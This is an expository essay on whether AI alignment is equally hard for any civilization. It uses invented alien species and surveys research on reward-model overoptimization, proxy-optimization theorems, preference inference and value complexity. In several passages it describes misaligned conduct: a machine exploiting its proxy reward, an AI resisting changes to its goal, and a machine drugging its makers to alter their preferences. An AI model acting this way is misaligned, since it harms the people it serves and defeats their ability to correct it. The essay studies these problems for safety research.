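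Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under two conditions, a machine that keeps optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push its builder's utility below any given level, however low. First, pushing the world ever further in any direction must eventually make it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact for every *u*.) Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Without the first condition, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

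The theorem depends heavily on its condition about how far a feature can fall. If a wall kept 0.9 units of water in the hatching pools, the machine could push the total down only to −0.01, and the Oru might never notice. The danger to a species therefore grows with how bad the things it forgot to mention can get. In the paper, "human" and "robot" stand for any designer and any AI, so nothing in the proof is specific to Earth.

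*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about objectives that depend only on outcomes and never change. It compares two robots. One runs on random settings, so it falls over and is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a random objective, and it may rearrange the world beyond recognition. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable machine with nearly any fixed objective of this kind produces a much worse outcome than the useless robot does. To prevent this by improving the objective, the designer would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about what it values. That amount depends on how complicated the designer species' values are.

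### Measurements on Earth's language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Human judgments were too expensive to collect for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters were trained on these labels. The team then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected.

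The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α determines the early gains and β determines how fast overoptimization reduces them. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gains are gone. The team chose this curve from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

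Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Gold scores for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so in this one comparison the more capable model did not exploit the proxy any sooner. Gao and colleagues point out that a purely regressional effect could never make the gold score fall, and they attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers a reward model overrates tend to be bad, as with the Tesk's dye.

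Later work has found much the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that overoptimization persists across RLHF, these direct methods and selection among finished answers.

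The initial rise in true reward before the fall is less dependable. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning using a proxy reward tied to surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, but the true reward stayed near zero throughout, so stopping early would not have helped.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how much extra feedback helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove, for an idealized model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain in true reward grows at best like

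√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. So *K* should grow roughly in line with log *M*. A smaller *K* wastes feedback, and a larger one risks overoptimization. They then trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold score grew about as slowly as predicted. For the smallest proxy the data can't distinguish √(log *M*) from plain log *M*, but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or to its square root.

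If the square-root law held exactly, doubling the gain would mean raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a species that had collected a thousand would need a trillion. Even a very patient civilization would gain little from collecting more of the same feedback.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge two limitations that all these experiments share. The gold model represents what people say they prefer, which may differ from what they want. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the curves don't include this adversarial effect, which may matter most with superintelligent AI.

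### What another species would share

Selection on error belongs to the *shared difficulty*, the part of the alignment problem that comes from mathematics or optimization and is therefore the same for every civilization. If a score is the sum of true value and error, selecting high scores favours both high value and high error, whether the selection is by a human, an Oru or a blind process like evolution. A better proxy reduces the error, but selection still acts on whatever error remains.

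How much a species loses by optimizing a proxy depends on *local traits*, the features of a civilization that change its odds. The Tesk lose more than the Oru because their error is larger, but they are harmed only if that error is also associated with low value. Whether very large errors occur depends on how a species builds its proxies, and the evidence that they are rare comes from two reward models on one planet. α and β are also local because they describe particular neural networks. Machines of another design might follow a curve with a much later peak or no peak at all.

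A species that knows how its own judgments are likely to err also has an advantage. In the model Aouad and colleagues use, the ideal proxy is the expected true reward given all the feedback so far. Optimizing this proxy too hard wastes effort but never lowers the expected true reward, because the proxy already discounts scores that are high by chance. But to build it, a species needs an accurate picture of its own errors, including those it would make in situations it has never met, which is where the extremal effect causes harm.

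### Stopping early and correcting often

All the worst results above come from optimizing a proxy very hard. A careful species could instead pick at random from the top 1% of ordinary options, an approach called *quantilization*. If one option in a million is a disaster that happens to score well, a random pick from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a disaster, whereas an exhaustive search for the highest score may select one. The loss in true value is modest. With the Oru's proxy, a pick from the top 1% has an expected true value of 1.88, compared with 2.83 for the option four standard deviations up.

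Marklund and colleagues give this idea some support by proving that limiting a machine's capability by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces something valuable. The right amount is hard to know. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score, which a real builder lacks. The usual KL penalty didn't help them find it, since in their experiments it acted just like stopping early and gave no more true reward for the same distance travelled. A builder can hold back some feedback as an independent check, as Garrabrant suggests, but the check is only as good as the builder's judgment of unfamiliar results. Mildness also gives up some of what makes superintelligent AI attractive, because if no ordinary plan cures the dying reefs, none of the top 1% of ordinary plans will either.

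Repeated feedback is more promising because it can improve the proxy in the region the machine has moved into. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to four would add as much as going from four to sixteen. They expected no improvement in the regressional effect.

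Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of repeated feedback with small language models. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and pooling the comparisons from every round worked far better than using only the latest. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and every method left a little overoptimization after the fourth. Models that overoptimized early often failed to recover unless the team restarted them from the original model, which the Oru could not do with their ocean.

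Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when correcting the proxy is enough. If the builder knows only that the proxy will rise, the safest course is to switch the machine off at once, since it might ruin an omitted feature for a tiny gain in an included one. The builder can do better if the machine is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted features only as much as the included ones can use. The builder can then put the features that currently matter most into the proxy and replace it as priorities shift. This guarantees steady improvement until the most important features matter about equally, provided that the machine changes the world slowly relative to how often the proxy is updated. If the machine can also hold every omitted feature constant, repeated updates lead to the best attainable state. Both methods require the machine to let the builder change the proxy, which a machine with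 its own goals would try to prevent.

The speed limit would affect some species more than others. The Oru breed so late in life that they may wait decades to learn whether a change to the reefs was good for their broods. A species that saw such results within days could let its machine work thousands of times faster and still correct it as many times over the same amount of work.

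## Whether every species' values are hard to specify

A species would not need a proxy if it could give its machine the goal itself. To do that, it would have to state what it values, or let the machine infer this from its makers' behaviour, and also make the machine pursue those values. A species might find one of these tasks easy and another impossible. For example, an Oru poet could describe exactly what the reefs mean to the Oru, and the machine could understand the description and still cover the seabed with artificial reefs.

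### Fragments of fitness

Humans struggle to state their values partly because they have so many, and nobody has found a short formula that yields them all. AI safety researchers call this the *complexity of value*. If this complexity comes from the way evolution works, other evolved species should have the same trouble.

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of an organism's genes, but an animal can't perceive how many copies a choice will leave. It can perceive food, mates, territory and its own young, which were correlated with reproductive success among its ancestors. A comment under Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes how Leda Cosmides and John Tooby built evolutionary psychology on this point in the late 1980s. In their account, a brain contains many adaptations that each handle one part of the problem, rather than pursuing fitness as such.

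Soares illustrates this with some offers that a creature devoted to its genes would accept. One is to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that finds safe, fertile places more reliably, and to adjust your charm so that you lose no mates. Another is to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would find the second offer abhorrent. They love their children, but would probably still love them if the children moved into computers and left their genomes behind. Another commenter points out that if humanity settled the galaxy, it would spread its genes further than any other animal has, and that this could happen without anyone wanting it for the sake of the genes.

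This explanation applies to any species, primate or not, that was shaped by selection and whose brain can't track reproduction directly. The Oru, for example, may have become attached to their ancestral reefs because eggs could survive where their ancestors had hatched.

Soares expects other species to value different fragments of fitness from the ones humans value. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that humans are kind because their kinder ancestors had more children, presumably by forming alliances more easily. A species could get the same benefit from a reputation for honesty, from minds that others can read, or by merging completely with its allies. Even if a species adopted some of its neighbours' goals, many details could vary, such as how many of those goals it adopted, how long it stayed patient and which kinds of cheating it punished. He also thinks human empathy may depend on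 a quirk of the brain, which seems to model other people with the same machinery it uses to model itself, so imagining someone's pain is painful.

If that is right, each evolved species has its own long list of values to write out, and one species' list is of little use to another. All the evidence for this pattern comes from animals on Earth.

### A species with simple values

Soares allows that some aliens may have simple goals, since nobody knows how much of the human mixture of values is an accident. The Murn, a third invented species, say they value only the number of living cells that carry their genes, a goal short enough to write on a card.

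Evolution would have difficulty producing the Murn, for the reasons just given, but it might do so given enough time. Soares suggests that humans came to care about so many others because they lived in groups, couldn't calculate what each act of kindness would gain them, and developed too fast for selection to remove the excess. A species that calculated well, and evolved under selection for millions of years longer before building AI, might have lost every drive that didn't help its members reproduce.

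The card might also leave something out. Suppose a machine could fill the ocean with vats of dividing Murn cells. If the Murn would object because the vats contain no families or songs, the card describes only a proxy for their values, and optimizing a proxy is dangerous. If they would be delighted, their values really are simple, but they would still have to decide whether a cell with one altered gene counts, a question their ancestors never faced. Even then, they would have much less to write down than the Oru, and much less to forget. The difficulty of stating a species' values therefore depends on how many goals it has and how well its members know them.

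### Preferences and mistakes

A species that can't state its values might let a machine infer them. The machine would have to separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is never enough to separate the two.

They describe an agent with three mathematical objects. Its *policy* π gives the action it takes in every situation. Its *reward function* *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, for how much the agent values it. Its *planner* *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. An explanation of the agent is a pair (*p*, *R*) for which

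*p*(*R*) = π.

The observer in their model knows the agent's whole policy and can predict everything the agent will ever do. But for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the same policy. Knowing the policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

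Suppose an Oru guards a hatching pool. It drives predators away from strong hatchlings but leaves when a predator approaches a weak one. The guard always behaves this way. A machine has this information and evaluates four possible explanations.

| What the guard values | How the guard chooses | What a machine serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong hatchlings live and weak ones die | Takes the best action | Protect the strong and leave the weak to predators |
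| Every hatchling lives | Takes the best action, except that the scent of a weak hatchling makes it flee | Protect them all |
| Strong hatchlings die and weak ones live | Takes the worst action | Feed the strong to predators and protect the weak |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Anything |

All four predict the same behaviour, so watching for longer won't help. Whatever the machine then does, the guard might have preferences under which the machine falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards.

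When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, the explanation that an agent wants nothing and follows a routine is about as simple as any can be, because its program is little more than the routine. The explanation that the agent plans perfectly and values only acting exactly as it does is about equally simple.

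Simplicity also can't tell a set of preferences from its exact opposite. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π,

so reversing both the preferences and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. That is how the third explanation of the guard comes from the first. "Take the best action" and "take the worst action" need programs of about the same length. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rescue the method.

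When two theories in physics make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong gives the example of general relativity and a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Engineers would build the same satellites with either. Two explanations of an agent may also make identical predictions but attribute different preferences to it, and an AI that maximizes one set of preferences may produce a very different world from an AI that maximizes the other. A commenter gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. An AI might conclude that he would rather not need the coffee. It might equally conclude that he wants heroin, since he would seek it out after trying it, and that he has been mistaken to avoid it.

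Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation humans would call reasonable is more complicated than the empty ones, but this part of their case is weaker. They argue that a reasonable explanation must contain a lot of detail about human bias, such as why irrelevant digits from a person's social security number seem to affect what that person will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Yet human behaviour is very complicated, and the true preferences and biases might be the shortest way to generate it. The empty explanations, which copy the behaviour, would then be slightly longer. An argument like theirs would also count against physics, where one could always replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that happens. This objection does not affect the reversal of sign, which alone is enough to cause a disaster.

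### Assumptions that break the tie

To choose between the explanations, the machine needs assumptions about values and rationality that no observation can supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. For example, if it assumes that the guard cares what happens to hatchlings and does better than chance at getting the outcome it wants, it can rule out the explanations in which the guard always takes the worst action or wants nothing.

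The machine still has to decide whether leaving the weak hatchlings is a choice or a mistake. It might assume that the Oru show their real preferences when they are calm and away from the scent. It could also examine the guard's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. One possible program estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she will probably win. Another estimates them from Bob's confidence and calls if she will probably lose. Both programs make the same call, but anyone who reads them can see that the first Alice wants money and the second wants to flatter Bob. In the Oru guard, the machine would check whether a judgement of the hatchling's strength leads to the decision or whether the scent triggers flight directly. To do so, it must already know what the parts of an Oru brain represent, which requires further assumptions.

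A human engineer would probably choose the explanation that the guard wants every hatchling to live, because humans assume parents want this. An Oru engineer would correctly choose the explanation that weak hatchlings are supposed to die.

Armstrong is somewhat hopeful because members of one species tend to share such assumptions. Humans mostly agree on when another human is angry, and mostly agree that alcohol impairs judgement. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and proposes extracting the assumptions humans already use and giving them to the AI. A commenter objects that these assumptions are no easier to extract than the preferences themselves. Armstrong agrees, but doesn't think extracting either is impossible.

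Humans also agree only partly on how to explain behaviour and what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument. A species whose members were more alike, or understood themselves better, would have firmer assumptions to pass on to its AI. Every species would still face the ambiguity, because the proof applies to any policy, but the means of resolving it would depend on the species.

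The machine may also have its own assumptions. Armstrong's *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* describes an alien researcher whose species is sincere when speaking publicly and with strong emotion. Studying humans, she concludes that they too mean what they say in emotional public speeches, and that their calm private remarks are mere politeness. Human behavior seems to confirm this, because people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private and then obey them. When humans calmly explain her error in private, she assumes they are being polite and agrees out of politeness. When they make the same point in passionate speeches, the speeches sound forced, so she adds a rule for ignoring such speeches, which makes her theory harder to correct.

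Some readers thought she should have been less sure of herself. A machine that knew its assumptions might be wrong would have reason to hold back, but even a small doubt can do damage if the machine can change the people it is studying. Armstrong and Mindermann show this in an appendix, and their argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a machine can leave the Oru alone, which achieves 0.6 of what they could possibly want. Or it can drug their water so that they happily polish shells all day. It is 99% sure that drugged Oru would still really want healthy reefs, which the polishing hardly disturbs, so that the result would be worth 0.598. It gives a 1% chance to the idea that polishing would then be what they truly want, in which case the result is worth 1. The average is

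0.99 × 0.598 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.602,

which is above 0.6, so the machine drugs the water.

### Aiming at a diamond

A superintelligent AI might need little help to discover what its makers value. It could study their values as it studies chemistry, and with luck it would make the right assumptions. Some researchers think that most of the difficulty lies in getting the AI to care about what it has learned. If they are right, humans would find it about as hard to build an AI that served an alien species, or chimpanzees so far as chimpanzees have goals, as one that served humans. It would also be hard to build an AI that made as much diamond as possible, even though diamond is just carbon atoms in a regular lattice and specifying it doesn't require listing values or inferring hidden preferences.

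Soares has long held a view of this kind, which he clarifies in *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023). He expects the first minds that humans build to be a messy collection of improvised parts, none of which contains the machine's goal. The goals such a mind eventually pursues will depend on how it resolves its internal conflicts. He thinks a strongly superintelligent AI will end up with something like a single goal, but by then it will not let anyone change that goal.

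People often answer the diamond problem by suggesting ways to train an AI to seek diamonds. Soares replies that, for all they know, the result would be an AI that cares a little about diamonds in some contexts. *Niceness is unnatural* describes how such a partial goal could disappear. An AI might be kind only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera. When it noticed this, it could extend its kindness to people it can't see or remove the kindness as an inconsistency, and training would have looked equally successful in both cases.

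If Soares is right, the Murn's card helps them less than it seems to. They can state their goal in a line, but they still have to build a machine that pursues it and keeps pursuing it as it becomes more intelligent. Most of the difficulty would then be in building that machine, the task that depends least on what a species values.

How much of the difficulty lies there is a matter of judgement, since nobody has measured it. Soares says his post is meant to clear up a misunderstanding, not to argue for the view. His prediction is also about what humans will build by default. He thinks they would have to favour methods that produce more legible and steerable minds, and that they are very unlikely to master those methods if they only try to make a mind that works. A species whose first thinking machines had readable goals might find those machines easy to aim.

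### Whether minds share concepts

A more hopeful view is that different minds will form much the same concepts about the same world. The concept of a diamond or a reef may be a *natural abstraction*, one that lets any mind predict a great deal while ignoring most of the detail. An AI that studied the ocean would then form the concept of a reef whether or not the Oru taught it, and they would only have to find that concept inside the AI and connect it to its goals.

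In *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope responds to Yudkowsky's point that the space of possible minds is vast and humans occupy a tiny corner of it. Pope expects real AI systems to cluster in a small part of that space, just as real data usually fills only a small part of the space that could contain it. He adds that AI systems learn by processes fairly similar to those in human brains, and mostly from text that humans wrote.

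These reasons don't apply equally well to other species. If minds agree because the world has a structure that any learner will find, the Oru and their machine should agree too. But if one mind agrees with another because it learned from the other's writing, the result shows only that learners pick up the concepts in what they read. Every AI we can examine was built by humans, and most of the best known learned from human text or photographs, so any similarity between their concepts and ours could have either cause. An AI trained only on ocean measurements, without anyone's descriptions, would be a fairer test of whether the world's structure is enough to produce agreement.

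Existing AI systems also show that minds can agree on ordinary cases without dividing up the world in the same way. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives the example of image classifiers, which can be fooled by changes to a picture that are too small for a human to notice. These classifiers may still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those they were trained on, and the essay suggests that the same might be true of AIs with alien motivations. But it also says that relying on such motivations to make a smarter-than-human AI refuse a chance to seize power is extremely dangerous.

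Different minds may be less likely to form the same concepts of value than the same concepts of things. Any mind that studies an ocean has a reason to notice reefs, because reefs explain where the fish are. It has less reason to draw the line between mercy and weakness where the Oru do, if that line reflects accidents of Oru evolution. Minds could also differ in their concept of consciousness. *A research agenda for the final year* (2026), which asks what to study if humanity is about to lose control to AI, notes that nobody knows how to fit consciousness into a world made of fundamental physics. A species that cared mainly about what its members feel could not count on its machine to form the right concept from physics alone.

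Even an AI that shared all its makers' concepts would have to care about the right ones. Natural abstractions would therefore help most with stating and inferring values. They would help make the AI care about those values only if its makers could attach its motives to a concept once they had found it.

### Ants that align humans

Even if a species succeeds at all three tasks, and its machine cares about exactly what its makers care about, in their own terms, those terms may be too narrow. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, points out that humans can't give examples of options no human could think of. He instead imagines that ants have aligned humans, and writes seven short memoirs by the humans who serve them.

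In the first memoir, the humans do what ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do, because they have never studied anything that wasn't an ant's concern. Other memoirs give the humans more freedom but keep their actions within limits that suit ants. Some humans learn what the disease is but are only allowed to tell the ants about it, and the ants can't understand. Others are allowed to lead an infected ant away from its colony, since an ant can recognize that action, but not to make an antifungal drug. The colonies collapse in all of these memoirs.

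Humans who can act freely do other things. In one memoir, they find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm the animals across much of the land and release them beside the ant colonies to spear them. In another, the anthill is sacred and nobody may alter it, so humans fill the galaxy with laboratories for protecting anthills on Earth. The ants never learn that other planets exist, and they can't settle any because that would change the anthill. In the last, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. The council's members disagree about this, and no ant can tell them who is right. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant.

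Conitzer considers several reasons why the gap between humans and superintelligent AI might not be like the gap between ants and humans. The gap might be smaller, or humans might be able to understand anything that matters, given enough time and the help of language, culture and AI. He finds the second idea more plausible but is not convinced. He notes that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after physicists developed it. He also sets aside the possibility that the weaker species improves its own brains.

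The analogy with ants is too pessimistic for any species that could build AI. Ants have no science and could never have aligned anyone. A technological species must be able to reason about things it has never seen and pass on what it learns, so its AI could explain at least some new options to it. It is unknown whether every important option can be explained to every such species. But intelligence alone doesn't let any species escape the problem, because a superintelligent AI is by definition far more intelligent than its makers.

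How much this matters depends on what the species values and what limits it puts on its machine. The Oru might treat their reefs as the ants treat the anthill, forbidding any change to them and accepting that they will miss whatever else the universe offers. They would keep what they already love, provided the machine could tell where a reef ends and the rest of the ocean begins. They could also stop at a machine only somewhat more intelligent than they are, and spend a few centuries learning to follow its explanations before building the next one.

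## How capable a species is when it builds AI

A species needs enough ability of its own to follow its AI's explanations or check its work. A remark by Bostrom gives a reason to think that technological species differ much less in this ability than one might expect from the ages of their planets, some of which are billions of years older than Earth and have had longer to produce clever animals.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expects that biological enhancement could raise human intelligence a long way, because evolution greatly increased intelligence in the human line without foresight, and he sees no reason to think it had reached a limit. He thinks humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were especially suited to it.

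Bostrom was writing about humans, but his reasoning extends to other species. Starting a technological civilization requires a minimum level of mental ability, which evolution approaches from below in small steps. Technology then advances much faster than brains evolve. A species that has just become able to farm, write and smelt metal will therefore build computers, and then AI, before it evolves to be much more intelligent. If so, other species that build AI should also be barely intelligent enough to start a technological civilization.

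The ability a species gains between the threshold and AI is roughly its gain per generation multiplied by the number of generations. Humans began farming about 10,000 years ago, or 400 generations ago if a generation is 25 years. If selection had raised average intelligence by a thousandth of a standard deviation per generation since then, humans would have gained 0.4 standard deviations, or 6 IQ points.

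If humans are at the threshold, hardly any species that builds AI can be much less intelligent than they are, however slowly technology advances. Soares gives no reason for leaving less intelligent species out of the guess, and this would be one. It is less certain that most species that build AI are only slightly above the threshold, because that depends on how quickly they get from the threshold to AI and on what held them back before.

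### Species with ability to spare

Other species may take much longer than humans to get from farming to computers. A species that took a million years, with generations as long as human ones, would evolve for 40,000 generations. Even at a tenth of the rate assumed above, its average intelligence would rise by four standard deviations, or 60 IQ points.

Such slow histories may be most common among the least intelligent species. Bostrom (2009), in an essay also called *Superintelligence*, describes intelligence as arguably the main limit on how fast human civilization develops. If so, a species that had only just reached the threshold might advance slowly and keep evolving until it was intelligent enough for its technology to develop faster than it evolved. Species that build AI would then cluster around that higher level of intelligence instead of the bare minimum. Humans may have followed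 this path, since anatomically modern people lived for well over 200,000 years before any of them farmed.

Selection may not keep favouring intelligence, though. Human brains may have shrunk since people began to farm and live in cities. Riché speculates that a species ten to a hundred times slower than humans could lose much of the ability it needs to reach space.

Long lives slow evolution but leave more time for learning. If an Oru generation lasts 100 years, only 100 generations pass in 10,000 years, so the Oru would evolve even less than humans did between their first farms and their first AI. But an Oru engineer with two centuries of practice might know far more than any human has time to learn.

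A civilization can also become more capable while its members' brains stay the same. Bostrom estimates that better organizations and networks raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps no more than a couple of percent a year. Even 2% a year, if sustained, would double a civilization's capacity every 35 years and multiply it by a thousand in 350. Two species with identical brains could therefore have very different abilities when they build AI, if one builds it a few centuries later in its development.

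Ability is also made up of different skills. Suppose that a technological civilization needs both skill at mathematics and skill at working in large groups. The Oru might have been superb mathematicians long before they could cooperate with anyone outside their own brood, while another species might have cooperated in the millions before it could do arithmetic. Each would start its civilization as soon as it reached the minimum in the skill it had lacked, so they would bring very different talents to AI.

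The threshold argument sets no minimum for an ability that technology doesn't require. Wisdom may be an example. Bostrom defines it as getting the important things approximately right. He imagines an organization that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but that neglects precautions against disasters that could end it and collapses after a short burst of explosive growth.

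A species may also be clever enough for technology but lack the body or the habitat for it. Armstrong's essay *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* gives some reason to think this is common. He argues that evolution reaches about a dolphin's level of intelligence fairly easily. Humans can't use their own existence as evidence, because only an intelligent species could ask the question. Chimpanzees and gorillas don't help either, because intelligent species tend to have intelligent close relatives. Dolphins are better evidence, since their last common ancestor with humans was a small mammal that lived among the dinosaurs. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably less than a centimetre long and had the simplest possible brain. Armstrong assumes that the small mammal was less intelligent than a modern octopus. Intelligence would then have evolved from almost nothing to an octopus's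 level on one branch, and from below that level to a dolphin's on another.

This leaves open how hard it is to get from a dolphin's intelligence to a human's, but it suggests that many planets have clever animals that build nothing. Commenters under the essay note that dolphins have no limb for fine manipulation, and that octopuses die after mating, so they can't pass a culture on to their young. If a species like that grew cleverer for millions of years and only then found a way to make tools, it would start its civilization far above the mental threshold. The Oru might be such a species, because they can't light a fire under water and may have had the brains for metalwork long before they found another way to do it.

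For this to happen, something must keep raising a species' intelligence while it has no technology. One commenter cites the hypothesis that humans became so clever by competing with each other for status, which might also happen in dolphins but not in solitary octopuses. *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a Philosophy Now article, argues that evolved intelligence has hard limits, including one set by the need to keep groups stable. If the lowest limit is only a little above the threshold, waiting would not make any species much more capable than humans.

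### Riché's sequence of races

Riché argued in 2025 that the individuals who shape spacefaring civilizations are probably more alike than most writers about aliens assume. He defines a civilization's shapers as the smallest group whose traits would give an observer 80% of the predictive power of knowing everyone's traits. He suggests that on Earth these might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top ten thousand if power is more dispersed.

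In his account, the shapers are the winners left after a series of races in which winners take nearly everything. Early spacefarers occupy the territory that later ones would have needed. The first intelligent species on a planet takes the best niches and prevents a second from arising. Further races then take place within that species.

| Competitors | Likely winners, according to Riché |
|---|---|
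| Kinds of biochemistry | Life that uses carbon and water |
| Planets | Worlds that stay habitable for billions of years but whose conditions vary |
| Species on one planet | Large-brained, social land animals that hunt and are unusually good at learning from each other |
| Regions | Places that have a large population, energy and trade routes early on |
| States | Those that favour science and economic freedom |
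| Firms | Large companies that sell digital products |
| Individuals | Political and business leaders, and highly able technical staff |

Riché thinks some of these races leave almost nobody but the winner, while others eliminate only a fraction of the competitors. If each of the seven races eliminated three quarters of the remaining competitors, about one in 16,000 would be left at the end. If each eliminated a quarter, about one in seven would be left.

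But a race can eliminate most competitors without making the survivors alike. Only one lottery player in a million may win, but we can't infer the winner's character from the win. If the first species to reach space is nearly always a fast learner, the races make fast learning typical of shapers. They make protecting the weakest young typical only if that also helps a species win.

Riché therefore adds a case for convergent evolution, where separate lineages develop similar traits because they face similar problems. He draws on work like that of the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum, who argues that competition, predators and the physics of movement and sound constrain complex animals on any planet. Riché extends this to minds and cultures. Animals that find food pleasant and injury painful leave more young, so pleasure and suffering may be widespread. Any large society must deal with members who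 benefit from common projects without contributing, and any that delegates work must also deal with agents who know more than those they work for. Riché expects these problems to favour norms of fairness, honesty and accountability.

Riché's post argues only for similarity and, as he acknowledges, reviews no arguments against it. Evolutionary biology supplies some. Eyes or similar organs have evolved at least 40 times on Earth, which suggests that they would evolve elsewhere too, but all those cases come from one planet. Technological civilization has arisen only once on Earth, so biologists can't compare cases to learn which traits go with it. Riché's profile of the winning species therefore describes the only known example. The lack of a second example doesn't show that technological species are rare or freakish, since on his own account the first would prevent others.

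Predictions from evolutionary theory are firmer than those based on counting cases on Earth, but more general. Natural selection occurs wherever things reproduce, offspring resemble their parents, and inherited differences affect how many offspring they leave, whatever the chemistry. Any alien complex enough to build a machine must therefore be a product of natural selection, or of a designer that was. But the theory doesn't predict that complex life will arise, and it can't predict what form particular traits will take over the long run, so it doesn't rule out eyeless aliens made of silicon.

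The theory also suggests a kind of species that would not fit the later races. On Earth, the great jumps in complexity came when separate individuals merged into a larger one, as single cells did in the first animals. Such mergers require the members to have almost perfectly aligned evolutionary interests. The cells of a body carry the same genes, so a hand cell passes its genes on by helping the sperm or egg cells. A worker termite shares on average half her genes with a sibling, as she would with her own offspring, so she can pass on her genes as well by helping the queen breed as by breeding. A technological species might consist of colonies whose members are at least this closely united. Riché's races between states, firms and individuals depend on members of the species competing with each other, so they would not occur in a species that was a single colony.

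Even if the races make shapers alike, they would do so in only some of the abilities that alignment requires. The races favour whoever builds AI and spreads fastest, and they don't directly reward making AI safe.

### Whether greater ability helps

Greater ability speeds up both AI research and alignment research, so its effect on a species' chances depends on which gains more. Suppose that building superintelligent AI takes *C* units of research and aligning it takes *A* units. A species of ability *s* completes *c*(*s*) units of AI research and *a*(*s*) units of alignment research a year. It builds the AI after *C*/*c*(*s*) years, and it will have learned to align it by then if

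*a*(*s*) / *c*(*s*) ≥ *A* / *C*.

An increase in ability that speeds up AI development and alignment research by the same factor doesn't change how much of the alignment work is done when the AI arrives. Suppose humans would need 100 years to build superintelligent AI and 150 years to learn to align it. They would be two thirds of the way through the alignment work when the AI arrived. A species twice as fast at both would need 50 and 75 years, so it would also be two thirds of the way through. A species twice as fast at building AI but four times as fast at alignment would need 50 and 37.5 years, so it would finish the alignment work in time. A species four times as fast at building AI but only twice as fast at alignment would need 25 and 75 years, so it would be one third of the way through.

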